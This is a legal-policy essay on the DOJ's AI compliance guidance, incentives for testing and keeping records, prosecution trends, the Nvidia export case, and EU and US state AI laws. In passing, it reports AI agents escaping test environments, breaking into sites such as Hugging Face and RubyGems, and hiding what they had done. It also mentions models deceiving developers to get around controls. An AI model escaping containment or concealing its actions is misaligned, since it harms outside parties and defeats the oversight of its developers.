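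Many of the lawyers blamed a 2020 ruling against Capital One. After a hacker stole data on 100 million of the bank's customers, its law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate. Mandiant's report explained which controls had failed and what to fix. A judge ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have looked much different without a lawsuit. The bank's existing contract with Mandiant counted against it, as did its sharing of the report with dozens of technical employees.

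Lawyers responded with restrictions that made the report less useful. Some hired investigators who had never worked with the client and had to learn its systems during the emergency. Many limited which employees saw the findings. Several didn't want written recommendations, because a client that received nine and followed three could look negligent after the next breach. Investigators complained that advice became garbled when lawyers passed it on, and that technical staff had no document to show executives when they asked for money. The worst-run companies were the least likely to get a report.

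Fear of lawsuits seemed to have less effect on whether companies tested their security before a breach. Most interviewees thought the fear could deter testing in theory, but that the benefit of keeping hackers out was far larger. Some lawyers did tone down the test results, and one had a damning assessment kept permanently in draft.

These interviews can't show how common each practice is. Even if the 23 lawyers had been a random sample, "about half" of them could represent anything from a third to 70% of all breach lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues chose mainly leading specialists and firms that insurers recommend, and didn't interview companies' own general counsel. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and the researchers suspect that some lawyers exaggerate the danger of one, which helps those lawyers keep control of profitable work.

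An AI developer could easily have its lawyers run an incident investigation in the same way. Its engineers might then hear only by phone why a model escaped, and the next team to build a test environment might not hear at all. The finding about testing is more reassuring, but it may not fully apply to AI. A bank tests its security largely to protect itself, whereas much of the benefit of testing whether a model can escape and attack other companies goes to those companies. Even a small legal risk could therefore deter a developer from running such tests.

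### One failed test, handled three ways

Suppose the pharmacy chain's agent bills a government health program for medicine nobody collected once it is in use. The table compares a chain that found this fault in testing and fixed it, one that found it and launched anyway, and one that never tested for it.

| Before launch | To a prosecutor | To someone suing |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the test, fixed and retested | Evidence of good faith and a working program | Shows the chain knew of the danger, but also that it took care |
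| Failed the test, launched unchanged | Possible evidence of knowledge, and of a paper program | The best document they could hope for |
| Never tested | Little evidence of knowledge, but a weak program | Must show that a careful company would have tested |

The chain that launched anyway is in the worst position. The test result proves only that its managers knew false claims could go out, not that they knew any had. But that may be enough for a civil case under the False Claims Act, which covers reckless disregard of the truth. In *SuperValu* (2023), a case about pharmacies' bills to government programs, the Supreme Court held that liability under the act depends on what the company actually believed. A memo saying that the agent bills for uncollected medicine is direct evidence of that belief.

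The chain that never tested is safer from a fraud charge than the one that ignored its test results, which is the strongest argument for the objection. Not testing protects it less against a negligence claim, because a careless company can be liable for a danger it didn't know about. The person suing would still have to pay experts to show what a test would have found.

However, a company can also decide what to do with test results, and it has much less to fear from testing if it intends to fix what it finds. Under the guidance, companies that expect to leave serious faults unfixed have the strongest reason not to test.

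No company fixes every fault. If the chain's tests find 40 faults and it fixes 36 before launch, a lawyer may later ask about the other four. It would help if someone had recorded at the time why those four could wait, what limits the agent would have until they were fixed, and who agreed to this. Leaving them out of the report would not protect the chain if the engineers still remembered them.

### What makes ignorance risky

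Prosecutors give credit for early detection, which gives companies some reason to look for problems, since a company that never tests is less likely to earn that credit. But the department's leniency doesn't bind anyone else. A customer who lost money can still press her full claim, even if the company was honest with prosecutors.

Congress may want the records too. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to use subpoenas, and lawmakers to ask how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterward. It advises companies to review their document-retention protocols. Cautious companies might respond by keeping better records, but nervous ones might keep fewer. Congress has long maintained that it doesn't have to respect attorney-client privilege, so having a lawyer supervise the tests may not keep the test records from a committee.

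Avoiding knowledge can be evidence of guilt, though only in narrow circumstances. A pharmacy chain isn't willfully blind just because it never thought to test its AI agent. But a manager might be willfully blind if an engineer told her that the agent was almost certainly billing for uncollected medicine and she canceled the audit to keep the answer out of the files. An email explaining why she canceled it could harm her more than the audit's findings would have.

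Leaving a bad test result unrecorded is risky because an engineer who ran the test could become a whistleblower and bring a False Claims Act case. Prosecutors also consider how companies encourage or discourage internal reports, as Jenner & Block's *Key Insights from DOJ’s September 2024 Update* notes. Under the March 2026 enforcement policy, a company that reports soon enough after an internal complaint can still qualify for a declination even if the employee told the government first, according to The Washington Times (2026). That gives the company a reason to act on the complaint. But a whistleblower can't reveal the result of a test nobody ran, so the threat of whistleblowing does more to encourage companies to keep records than to run tests.

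### Logs that privacy law says to delete

Companies also delete logs for reasons other than hiding misconduct, such as complying with privacy law. Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to handle refunds for European customers. The logs contain names, card details and the illnesses that made people cancel. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the airline to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and in many cases to delete it on request.

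The GDPR has exceptions for data that a company needs for legal claims or must keep under EU or national law. An American memo that creates no legal obligations doesn't trigger the second exception. The airline would have to justify keeping the logs some other way, such as by showing that it needs them to investigate errors or defend itself in court. It would be hard to justify keeping every conversation in full indefinitely.

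Deleting everything after thirty days is also risky, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges and an investigation might begin long after the logs are gone. Routine deletion is usually legal, but a company must stop once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't started.

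A lawsuit against OpenAI showed how the two duties can conflict. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy. Its duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September. The company said the order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because it never stored their data.

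The airline could also choose zero data retention and keep its own log of refunds that it could show prosecutors. For each refund, the log would record the time, the amount, the agent's instructions and version, and who approved it. The log would identify the customer only by a booking number, and the booking system would delete her name on its usual schedule.

Such a log would show what the agent did but not always why. If a customer tricked the agent into paying her twice, the evidence would be in her message. The airline could keep the full text longer when a refund was large or had triggered an alert, and delete the rest sooner. It should write down its reasons when it sets the schedule, because a schedule adopted a week after a complaint will look suspicious even if the purpose was to protect privacy.

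Anthropic could search 481 million test transcripts for break-ins only because it had kept them. Transcripts of a developer's own tests usually contain much less personal data than customer conversations, so privacy is a weaker reason to delete them.

### Protecting companies that look

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewarded self-policing since 1995 without making audits secret. A company qualifies for the most generous terms of its audit policy if it finds a violation through a regular audit or compliance system, reports it within 21 days, fixes it, usually within 60 days, and meets several other conditions. The EPA then waives the part of the civil penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. It can still collect what the company saved by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm. The agency says it won't routinely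 ask for audit reports to start investigations.

More than twenty states went further and made environmental audits privileged or gave companies immunity for violations they reported. The EPA opposed such laws because they could hide evidence from regulators and the public. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement and if they had immunity, which suggests that both the threat of punishment and leniency encourage reporting.

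The EPA's approach is difficult to copy for AI. A factory that exceeds its pollution limit has broken a rule, and the agency can waive the penalty. A developer whose model fails a safety test usually hasn't broken any rule, so there is no penalty to waive. The developer is more worried that someone will use the test result against it after a later accident.

Fair-lending law offers a closer model. Since 1996, a lender that sends out testers posing as borrowers to check whether its staff discriminate has been able to keep the results from regulators and people suing it. The lender gets this protection only if it takes appropriate corrective action when a test finds likely discrimination, and loses it by using the results in its own defense. A similar law for AI would protect the chain that fixed its agent but not the one that launched without a fix. But courts would have to judge whether a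 fix was good enough, and companies might label any embarrassing document a protected test.

For cybersecurity, Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting investigations after a breach, even if the company shares them with insurers or regulators. In exchange, the company would have to disclose specified facts about what happened. The proposal wouldn't protect tests done before a breach, because Schwarcz and colleagues found little sign that companies were avoiding those tests. This approach would suit AI incidents well because a developer's engineers could write frankly about why a model escaped, and the companies it attacked would still get the logs showing what it did. Whether AI tests also need protection depends on whether developers are avoiding them, which nobody appears to have measured.

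Confidential reporting of near misses is another option. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use the reports to punish them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The system works partly because there are so many pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a report of an unusual escape would probably identify the company even without its name.

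The Justice Department can't create a privilege in a memo, but it could promise, as the EPA did, not to request test reports just to find something to investigate. It could also publish examples of companies that failed a test, acted on the result and got credit for doing so. Either step would make it easier for a compliance officer to argue for testing, though the company's lawyers would still have to worry about others who might sue.

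## Will prosecutors apply the guidance to AI companies?

How much a company worries about its test records should depend partly on how likely prosecutors are to look at them. Federal prosecutors convict few companies. Using Sentencing Commission data, the watchdog group Public Citizen counted about 90 convicted companies and other organizations in fiscal 2021, about 100 in 2022 and about 110 in 2023, compared with roughly 300 in 2000. Most were small. Large companies more often get deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements. Prosecutors signed 20 to 40 of these in most years of the decade before 2025.

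Monitors were rarer still. Among well-known companies, prosecutors required them at Glencore and Stericycle in 2022, at Binance in 2023, and at TD Bank, RTX and Austal USA in 2024.

A company cares about its own chance of punishment if it commits a crime, so low numbers alone don't make the threat empty. But that chance doesn't have to fall far to remove the incentive to monitor. In the earlier example with a $500 million penalty, a company that didn't monitor its employees expected to pay $10 million if prosecutors punished every crime the government detected. If they pursue only a share *p* of those crimes, it expects to pay $10 million × *p*. Monitoring still costs $5 million, so even a company that is sure of a declination saves money by monitoring only if *p* is above 50%.

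### What changed in 2025

When Todd Blanche restarted foreign bribery enforcement in June 2025, after President Trump's pause, he told prosecutors to favor cases that involved cartels, harmed identifiable American competitors or threatened national security. He also told them to look for guilty individuals and not "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". These instructions apply only to foreign bribery, but if prosecutors took the same attitude to AI, they would have little interest in a company whose AI agent broke the law without anyone intending it.

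Bribery cases against companies continued on a smaller scale. In August 2025 prosecutors declined to charge the insurer Liberty Mutual after it reported bribes at its Indian subsidiary. In October they indicted the parent company of the voting-machine maker Smartmatic, which denies the charges. In November a Guatemalan telephone company agreed to pay about $118 million under a deferred prosecution agreement.

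In May 2025, the Criminal Division told prosecutors to weigh the cost of a monitor against its benefits more strictly. Its policy capped monitors' hourly rates, required prosecutors to approve their budgets, and called for the company, the monitor and the government to meet at least twice a year. The division also reviewed its existing monitorships, and Glencore's ended early.

However, one of the policy's criteria could work against AI developers. Prosecutors are supposed to consider whether another government body already oversees the company. They cited the FAA's supervision as one reason not to impose a monitor on Boeing, but no federal agency supervises AI developers in a comparable way.

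Prosecutors still convicted a large technology company that year. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to export control violations and pay more than $140 million for selling its products to a Chinese military university. An AI company would be taking a real risk if it assumed this administration wouldn't prosecute American technology firms, at least where national security is involved.

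Public Citizen reported that by August 2025 the administration had dropped or halted enforcement against more than 150 companies. The group is a critic of the administration, and its total combines civil and criminal matters, but it still seems unlikely that enforcement against companies had continued as usual.

### The Fraud Division

The White House announced the National Fraud Enforcement Division in January 2026 to pursue fraud against federal programs, businesses and private citizens. An October memo tells its prosecutors to follow the corporate enforcement policies that apply across the Justice Department, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. The law firm Mayer Brown called the memo the department's most detailed explanation yet of how the division will investigate and charge companies.

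The division also plans a whistleblower program to attract tips about business fraud, as Appel (2026) reported in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*. Its Corporate Enforcement Section will check whether companies keep the promises they make in criminal resolutions. These checks matter more now that there are fewer monitors, but Boeing's case suggests prosecutors find them difficult.

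The new division makes some AI cases more likely than others. The pharmacy chain's billing agent sends claims to government health programs, so its mistakes cost the government money, and a case about them would be close to the division's main purpose. A case against a developer whose model breaks out of a test environment would be much further from that purpose, unless the developer had lied about its safeguards.

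### A prosecutor who doesn't want to regulate

Blanche's caution about AI resembles his earlier policy on cryptocurrency. In an April 2025 memo titled "Ending Regulation By Prosecution", he disbanded the department's cryptocurrency enforcement team. He told prosecutors not to go after exchanges for what their users did or for unwitting violations of regulations. Prosecutors should focus instead, he wrote, on people who defrauded investors or used cryptocurrency for crimes such as terrorism and drug trafficking.

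Attorney General Todd Blanche opposed new AI laws in September 2026, saying "We don't need it" (Charles 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). He pointed to existing regulations and favored cautious enforcement. Just over two months later, he issued the memo on AI compliance programs, which includes a promise to "investigate and prosecute SI misconduct", as Smalley reported.

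The memo creates no new offense, so Blanche's opposition to new AI rules does not legally conflict with prosecuting people who use AI to commit fraud.

The line between guidance and obligation is less clear in practice. Stephen Weiss of the AI task force said in the Department of Justice announcement that companies using AI "must do so responsibly". That sounds like an obligation, although the memo creates none. If prosecutors brought several cases in which missing agent logs led to harsher treatment, companies would treat logs as compulsory whatever the memo's cover page says.

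The cryptocurrency policy may be a fair guide to which AI cases Blanche's department will choose. If prosecutors took the same approach, they would charge a person who uses a chatbot to cheat investors and mostly leave the chatbot's developer alone. This is an inference from a different industry, and an AI incident that killed people or damaged a power grid would probably change the department's priorities quickly.

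### Who has been charged so far

The table gives some prominent federal criminal cases connected with AI.

| Date | Allegation | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Used bots to stream AI-generated songs and collect royalties | A musician |
| 2025 | Raised over $40 million for a shopping app whose "AI" was largely human workers | The app's founder |
| 2025 | Smuggled Nvidia chips to China | A small Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner |
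| March 2026 | Diverted servers containing AI chips to China | Three people |
| December 2026 | Diverted servers to China for the data center company Megaspeed | An electronics executive |

Only one of the defendants, Hao Global, is a company, and it is so small that its case gives little evidence of how prosecutors would treat larger ones. In the first two cases, people allegedly used AI to cheat or lied about having it. The other three are about hardware. None of the five cases required prosecutors to work out who was responsible for something an AI system did by itself.

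The chip cases also involve the kind of intent prosecutors find easiest to prove, though the charges are still allegations. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes false documents, a pass-through company and dummy servers set up to fool inspectors. The December indictment, reported in Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), accuses the executive of conspiring to divert servers.

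Prosecutors do not appear to have credited a company for its AI controls, or faulted one for lacking them, in any published federal criminal resolution. The closest examples involve credit for ordinary data analysis. Prosecutors praised Albemarle in 2023 for using data to measure how well its compliance program worked, and SAP in 2024 for extending its data analytics to more than 150 countries. Neither company's misconduct involved AI.

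The clearest example of a company being faulted for its AI controls comes from a state attorney general. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that, among other things, it had failed to test its AI lending models for discrimination. The settlement required Earnest to set up written policies, tests and risk assessments for the models. This was a civil case under consumer protection and fair-lending law, and the attorney general didn't have to prove that anyone at Earnest meant to discriminate.

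### Nvidia

The most prominent debate about whether the Justice Department will apply its own guidance concerns Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI. The US government restricts exports of the best of these chips to China. The department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia's, over possible export violations. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

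Before that, Megaspeed had made $13.3 billion in deals for Nvidia hardware, according to a Reuters report on its records cited in *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia 'because of who they are', not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (clip in ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 12-6-26*, 2026).

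None of this proves that Nvidia broke the law. A seller isn't guilty of smuggling just because a customer lied about where the goods were going. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also complained that Nvidia sold at least 879,000 powerful chips to companies linked to China's military. But Appel (2026) reported in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* that the Commerce Department had approved those sales, so critics can more easily blame them on government policy than on Nvidia.

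Criminal liability depends on what people at Nvidia knew. In November, 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked Blanche to investigate whether the company had kept selling to customers after it had evidence of smuggling, or had "deliberately blinded itself". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organized their letter (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). The letter's wording closely follows the legal test for willful blindness, but a request for an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

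The dispute became more political because of Huang's personal life. He resigned that month after reports of an affair with a woman whose company was Megaspeed and whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Blanche cautioned against assuming she is a spy. The board reinstated Huang less than two weeks after he resigned, having heard from senior government officials. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump took credit for persuading the board.

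Nvidia said in its announcement that it was looking for a chief compliance officer, a new position. It had also recently formed a board committee on national security and export controls. A separate committee of independent directors would finish investigating the reported foreign intelligence effort aimed at Huang, who had promised to cooperate.

Blanche has repeatedly called Nvidia a "good corporate citizen". On 6 December he said this meant giving the government information when it needs it and having a program for complying with export controls. But he added "up to this point today" and promised to charge anyone at the company found to have committed a crime, according to *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (Ma, 2026). He also said Nvidia was not a target of the Megaspeed investigation. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia for information about Megaspeed and Super Micro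 servers, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

Andrew Weissmann thinks this is favoritism. He ran the Fraud Section when it published the first ECCP in 2017 and has since become a prominent critic of Trump. The day after Blanche issued the AI memo, Weissmann wrote that the department was "plainly NOT applying" it to Nvidia and had left out the words "Except when you are a friend of the President." He had already argued that a company shouldn't count as a good corporate citizen before it has investigated itself, according to Raw Story's *'Insane': Ex-prosecutor appalled by DOJ's blind eye to 'biggest red flag'* (2026).

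Part of his charge is weak. The AI memo mainly covers what companies let their AI do, but the allegations about Nvidia concern where its chips went, so the general questions in the ECCP fit them better. Prosecutors apply either document when they suspect the company of a crime, and Blanche says they have no evidence of one. A company can also have a compliance program without a chief compliance officer, because other lawyers and managers can do the work. Still, the gap is surprising at one of the world's largest companies, and prosecutors would want to know why nobody had filled it.

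Weissmann's criticism of the praise is stronger. Under the ECCP, prosecutors are supposed to assess whether a program works, not just whether it exists. By Blanche's definition, a company can be a good citizen because it has a program and answers questions. He praised Nvidia while its own investigation was unfinished and, by its account, it was still looking for someone to run compliance. If prosecutors later had to judge the program, they would be reviewing something their boss had already endorsed on television.

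Outsiders can't tell whether friendship with the president explains the department's attitude. The department may lack evidence against Nvidia, and a cooperative supplier is valuable to prosecutors chasing smugglers. But a competitor's lawyer watching the dispute might reasonably conclude that political connections help at least as much as a good compliance program. If many companies came to believe this, rightly or wrongly, they would have less reason to spend money on controls.

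### What prosecutors in Washington don't control

A company that relies on the current department's restraint also has to consider whether the next administration will share it. Prosecutors usually have five years to charge a crime, so they could charge one committed at an AI company in December 2026 until December 2031. The next president takes office in January 2029, which would give the new administration's prosecutors nearly three years to bring the case. For fraud that affects a bank, the deadline is ten years.

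That calculation follows from existing law, but any claim that a new administration would use the time is a forecast. A company can also reduce the risk by settling now, since a non-prosecution agreement would normally stop later prosecutors from charging the same conduct. A president can pardon a company too, as Trump did in March 2025 for the operator of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, which had pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act.

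State attorneys general can act without the Justice Department's permission. Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest is evidence that they will look at AI controls. So is Texas's September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarizes hospital patients' records. Texas alleged that the company had exaggerated how rarely its software made things up. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises. Neither case was criminal, and both were small by the standards of a large AI developer.

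The November elections put new attorneys general in office in some states, and WilmerHale advises companies to assess their exposure there. It also advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and the states. A state could investigate whether a company that signed the Accord and then skipped the outside audits had misled its customers. No state appears to have brought such a case.

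Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. WilmerHale expects them to question the Commerce Department about how it approved chip exports and whether political or industry pressure influenced its decisions. They may also examine companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom. Democrats have already opened one investigation into the approval of chip sales to China. Congress can't bring criminal charges, but it can obtain documents and sworn testimony that a later administration's prosecutors could use.

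Even if federal prosecutors hold back, whistleblowers can already use the False Claims Act to sue companies that do business with the government. They filed 979 such suits in fiscal 2024 and about 1,300 in 2025, both records at the time. If the Justice Department declines to join a suit, the whistleblower can continue alone. The department can also ask a judge to dismiss the suit, but it does this in only a small share of cases.

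## Does enforcement guidance shape practice more than regulation?

State settlements and whistleblower suits rest on binding law. Several legislatures have also written binding rules about AI controls, but most of those rules are too new to compare fairly with the prosecutors' questions. Privacy provides the best evidence on whether open-ended enforcement or detailed rules change companies more.

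### Privacy officers in five countries

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders. Critics at the time considered American privacy law weak and confusing. No general privacy statute covered most companies, and the main enforcer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relied on a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. Even so, leading companies had given serious power to their privacy officers, whose job had barely existed ten years earlier.

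The interviews suggest that vagueness helped. If an executive knew the FTC might object to some new use of customers' data, but not which one, she couldn't protect the company by following a list. She needed someone to predict what customers, regulators and campaigners would find unacceptable. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) describes one officer whose bosses asked for a "wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to work out what that meant. The officers spent about half their time with people outside the company. They also wanted trained staff in each business unit who could raise privacy problems while engineers were still designing a product.

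The 2013 article compared these companies with companies in Germany, France and Spain. The French regulator ran a large registration system with detailed instructions, and the Spanish one publicly punished companies that broke formal requirements. Privacy officers in both countries spent much of their effort meeting those requirements. Bamberger and Mulligan's 2015 book *Privacy on the Ground* added Britain and found the strongest practices in the United States and Germany, where the rules were more ambiguous.

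The German example makes it hard to conclude from this that guidance shapes practice more than regulation. German privacy law was comprehensive and more detailed than American law, and it required companies above a certain size to appoint an independent data protection officer. But German regulators mostly gave advice and negotiated codes with each industry, and they had no power to issue binding regulations, so companies had considerable freedom over what the officer did. American companies also faced some precise rules, such as state laws requiring them to tell customers about data breaches. The FTC also enforces a statute against companies that may have committed no crime, which Justice Department prosecutors can't do.

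The evidence in Mulligan and Bamberger's *The Modern Privacy Function* comes from almost one hundred interviews. The researchers deliberately chose leaders, so the findings may not apply to ordinary companies. They also studied how companies organized privacy work, not whether customers' data was safer. Facebook had an FTC-ordered privacy program and outside assessments that found its controls effective, yet in 2019 it paid a $5 billion penalty for violating the order.

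German officers told the researchers that they could comply fully with the law, while French and Spanish officers often said that full compliance was impossible. A French officer who had worked in the other countries thought the Germans used "compliance" to mean a process they could run well, and the others used it to mean a set of formalities they had to complete. A detailed rulebook may therefore leave a company less confident that it has obeyed the law.

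### When "reasonable" was too vague

Vague requirements are hard to enforce when an agency has to prove in court that a company disobeyed them. The FTC ordered LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect patient data after file-sharing software on a work computer exposed the details of about 9,300 patients. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2018. Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) explains that the judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice. But WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* (2018) quotes their objection that the order held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

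The court considered how the order would be enforced. If the FTC thought LabMD had disobeyed it, the agency would have to show a violation by clear and convincing evidence, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2018). The FTC's expert might testify that a reasonable laboratory would encrypt its files, and LabMD's expert might disagree. The order had no provision that would settle the dispute, so the judge would be inventing the requirement after LabMD had supposedly broken it. Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Reins in the Federal Trade Commission* adds that the answer could depend on the date of the hearing, since industry practices change.

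This objection doesn't apply to the ECCP, which consists of questions for prosecutors to consider and sets no requirements a company could violate. Prosecutors can weigh whether a company's monitoring was reasonable without first defining "reasonable." But the problem would return if a judge ordered a convicted company to run an "effective" AI monitoring program and prosecutors later accused it of failing to do so. Deferred prosecution agreements largely avoid this problem, since prosecutors usually reserve the right to declare a breach themselves, as they did with Boeing.

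Enforcers often make their requirements more specific over time. Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD* predicted that the FTC might write more specific orders, and the agency later did, requiring safeguards such as encryption. Even before the LabMD ruling, Solove and Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the agency's standards had become so specific that they resembled rules. The Justice Department's questions about AI could also come to resemble rules, but only if prosecutors resolve enough AI cases to show companies what they accept.

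### What AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

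The Act is binding but gives little detail on how to do any of this. Much of its content depends on a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Developers that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories assess four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. They generally bring in outside evaluators and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code and that Meta refused.

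The Act also covers deployers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. They will have to assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such systems. Unlike the Act, the December 2026 memo can't set a minimum, so companies still have to guess how long prosecutors would expect them to keep an agent's logs.

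California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

- In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and manages the dangers of using its models internally. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.
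- In New York, a developer must publish similar plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version of the bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

California's law addresses the LabMD problem by having each developer write its own safety framework, so the state doesn't have to define reasonable safety. A developer can then be fined for not following its framework. A court can compare a developer's conduct with its own words much more easily than with a general standard. But a developer can protect itself by promising little, and it can weaken the framework later, though it must publish and explain the change.

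The reporting duty is also narrower than it sounds, because California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not have counted. OpenAI's later incidents, in which agents tried to hide what they had done, come closer to meeting the definition.

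Neither state's laws specify how developers should isolate a model during testing, so an engineer looking for a technical standard would find about as little in them as in the ECCP.

### The federal government against state laws

The Justice Department is also trying to remove some state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order directed it to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose main job is to challenge them, according to Mondaq. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) memo quotes President Trump's complaint that state laws create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". A separate body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, helped produce the compliance memo eleven months later. The department is therefore encouraging companies to welcome independent testing while also looking for state AI laws to challenge.

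An executive order can't cancel a state law; that takes Congress or a court. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. No court appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but a developer deciding how much to spend on complying with them has to consider that a court might.

### Can Europe regulate a model in testing?

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their AI agents' break-ins. The investigations could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission officially said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

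Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient. The office's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Under security, it asks whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Prosecutors would need to suspect a crime before demanding an answer, while the AI Office could ask without that suspicion.

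The companies may reply that the Act doesn't apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The models escaped during tests, and the model most involved in the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is essentially product legislation, so applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions.

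The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are exempt. The Act's preamble gives this view some support. It exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer whose internal model helps build its next commercial model could have trouble meeting the first condition.

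The Commission also has a practical argument. If the duties began only at release, a developer could wait to assess the risk of a model escaping until after months of tests in which it might already have escaped. But a court might still read the exemption broadly. The Commission might have a better chance arguing that a developer assessed a released model's risks badly, with the tests as evidence, than arguing that the tests themselves were the violation.

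Its power to restrict or recall a model is also less useful when the model isn't for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the model involved and switched to another. He wants regulators to specify which precautions they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a developer fixes a safety problem.

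A duty to report does not ensure that companies do so. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. Unlike a failure to follow guidance, the missing report could itself be a violation, even if nobody committed a crime.

### The two approaches compared

| | Justice Department guidance | EU rules for the riskiest models | California and New York laws |
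|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A suspected crime | A model above the size threshold, though coverage of testing is disputed | A model above the size threshold, usually from a developer with over $500m in revenue |
| Timing | After the suspected crime | Before and after release | Published plans, reports before release, and deadlines after incidents |
| Precision | Open questions | Broad duties, with detail in a voluntary code | Firm deadlines, but developers write their own safety frameworks |
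| Companies covered | Any company that US prosecutors can charge | A few large developers | A few large developers |
| Who checks | Prosecutors, sometimes a monitor | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | State officials, mostly from reports and published plans |
| Penalty | None for ignoring the guidance, but a harsher outcome for a crime | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Up to $1m per violation, or $3m for repeats in New York |
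| Speed of revision | Five ECCP versions from 2017 to 2024, then the 2026 memo | Over five years from proposal to enforcement, but the code can change faster | About a year from SB 53's introduction to its taking effect |

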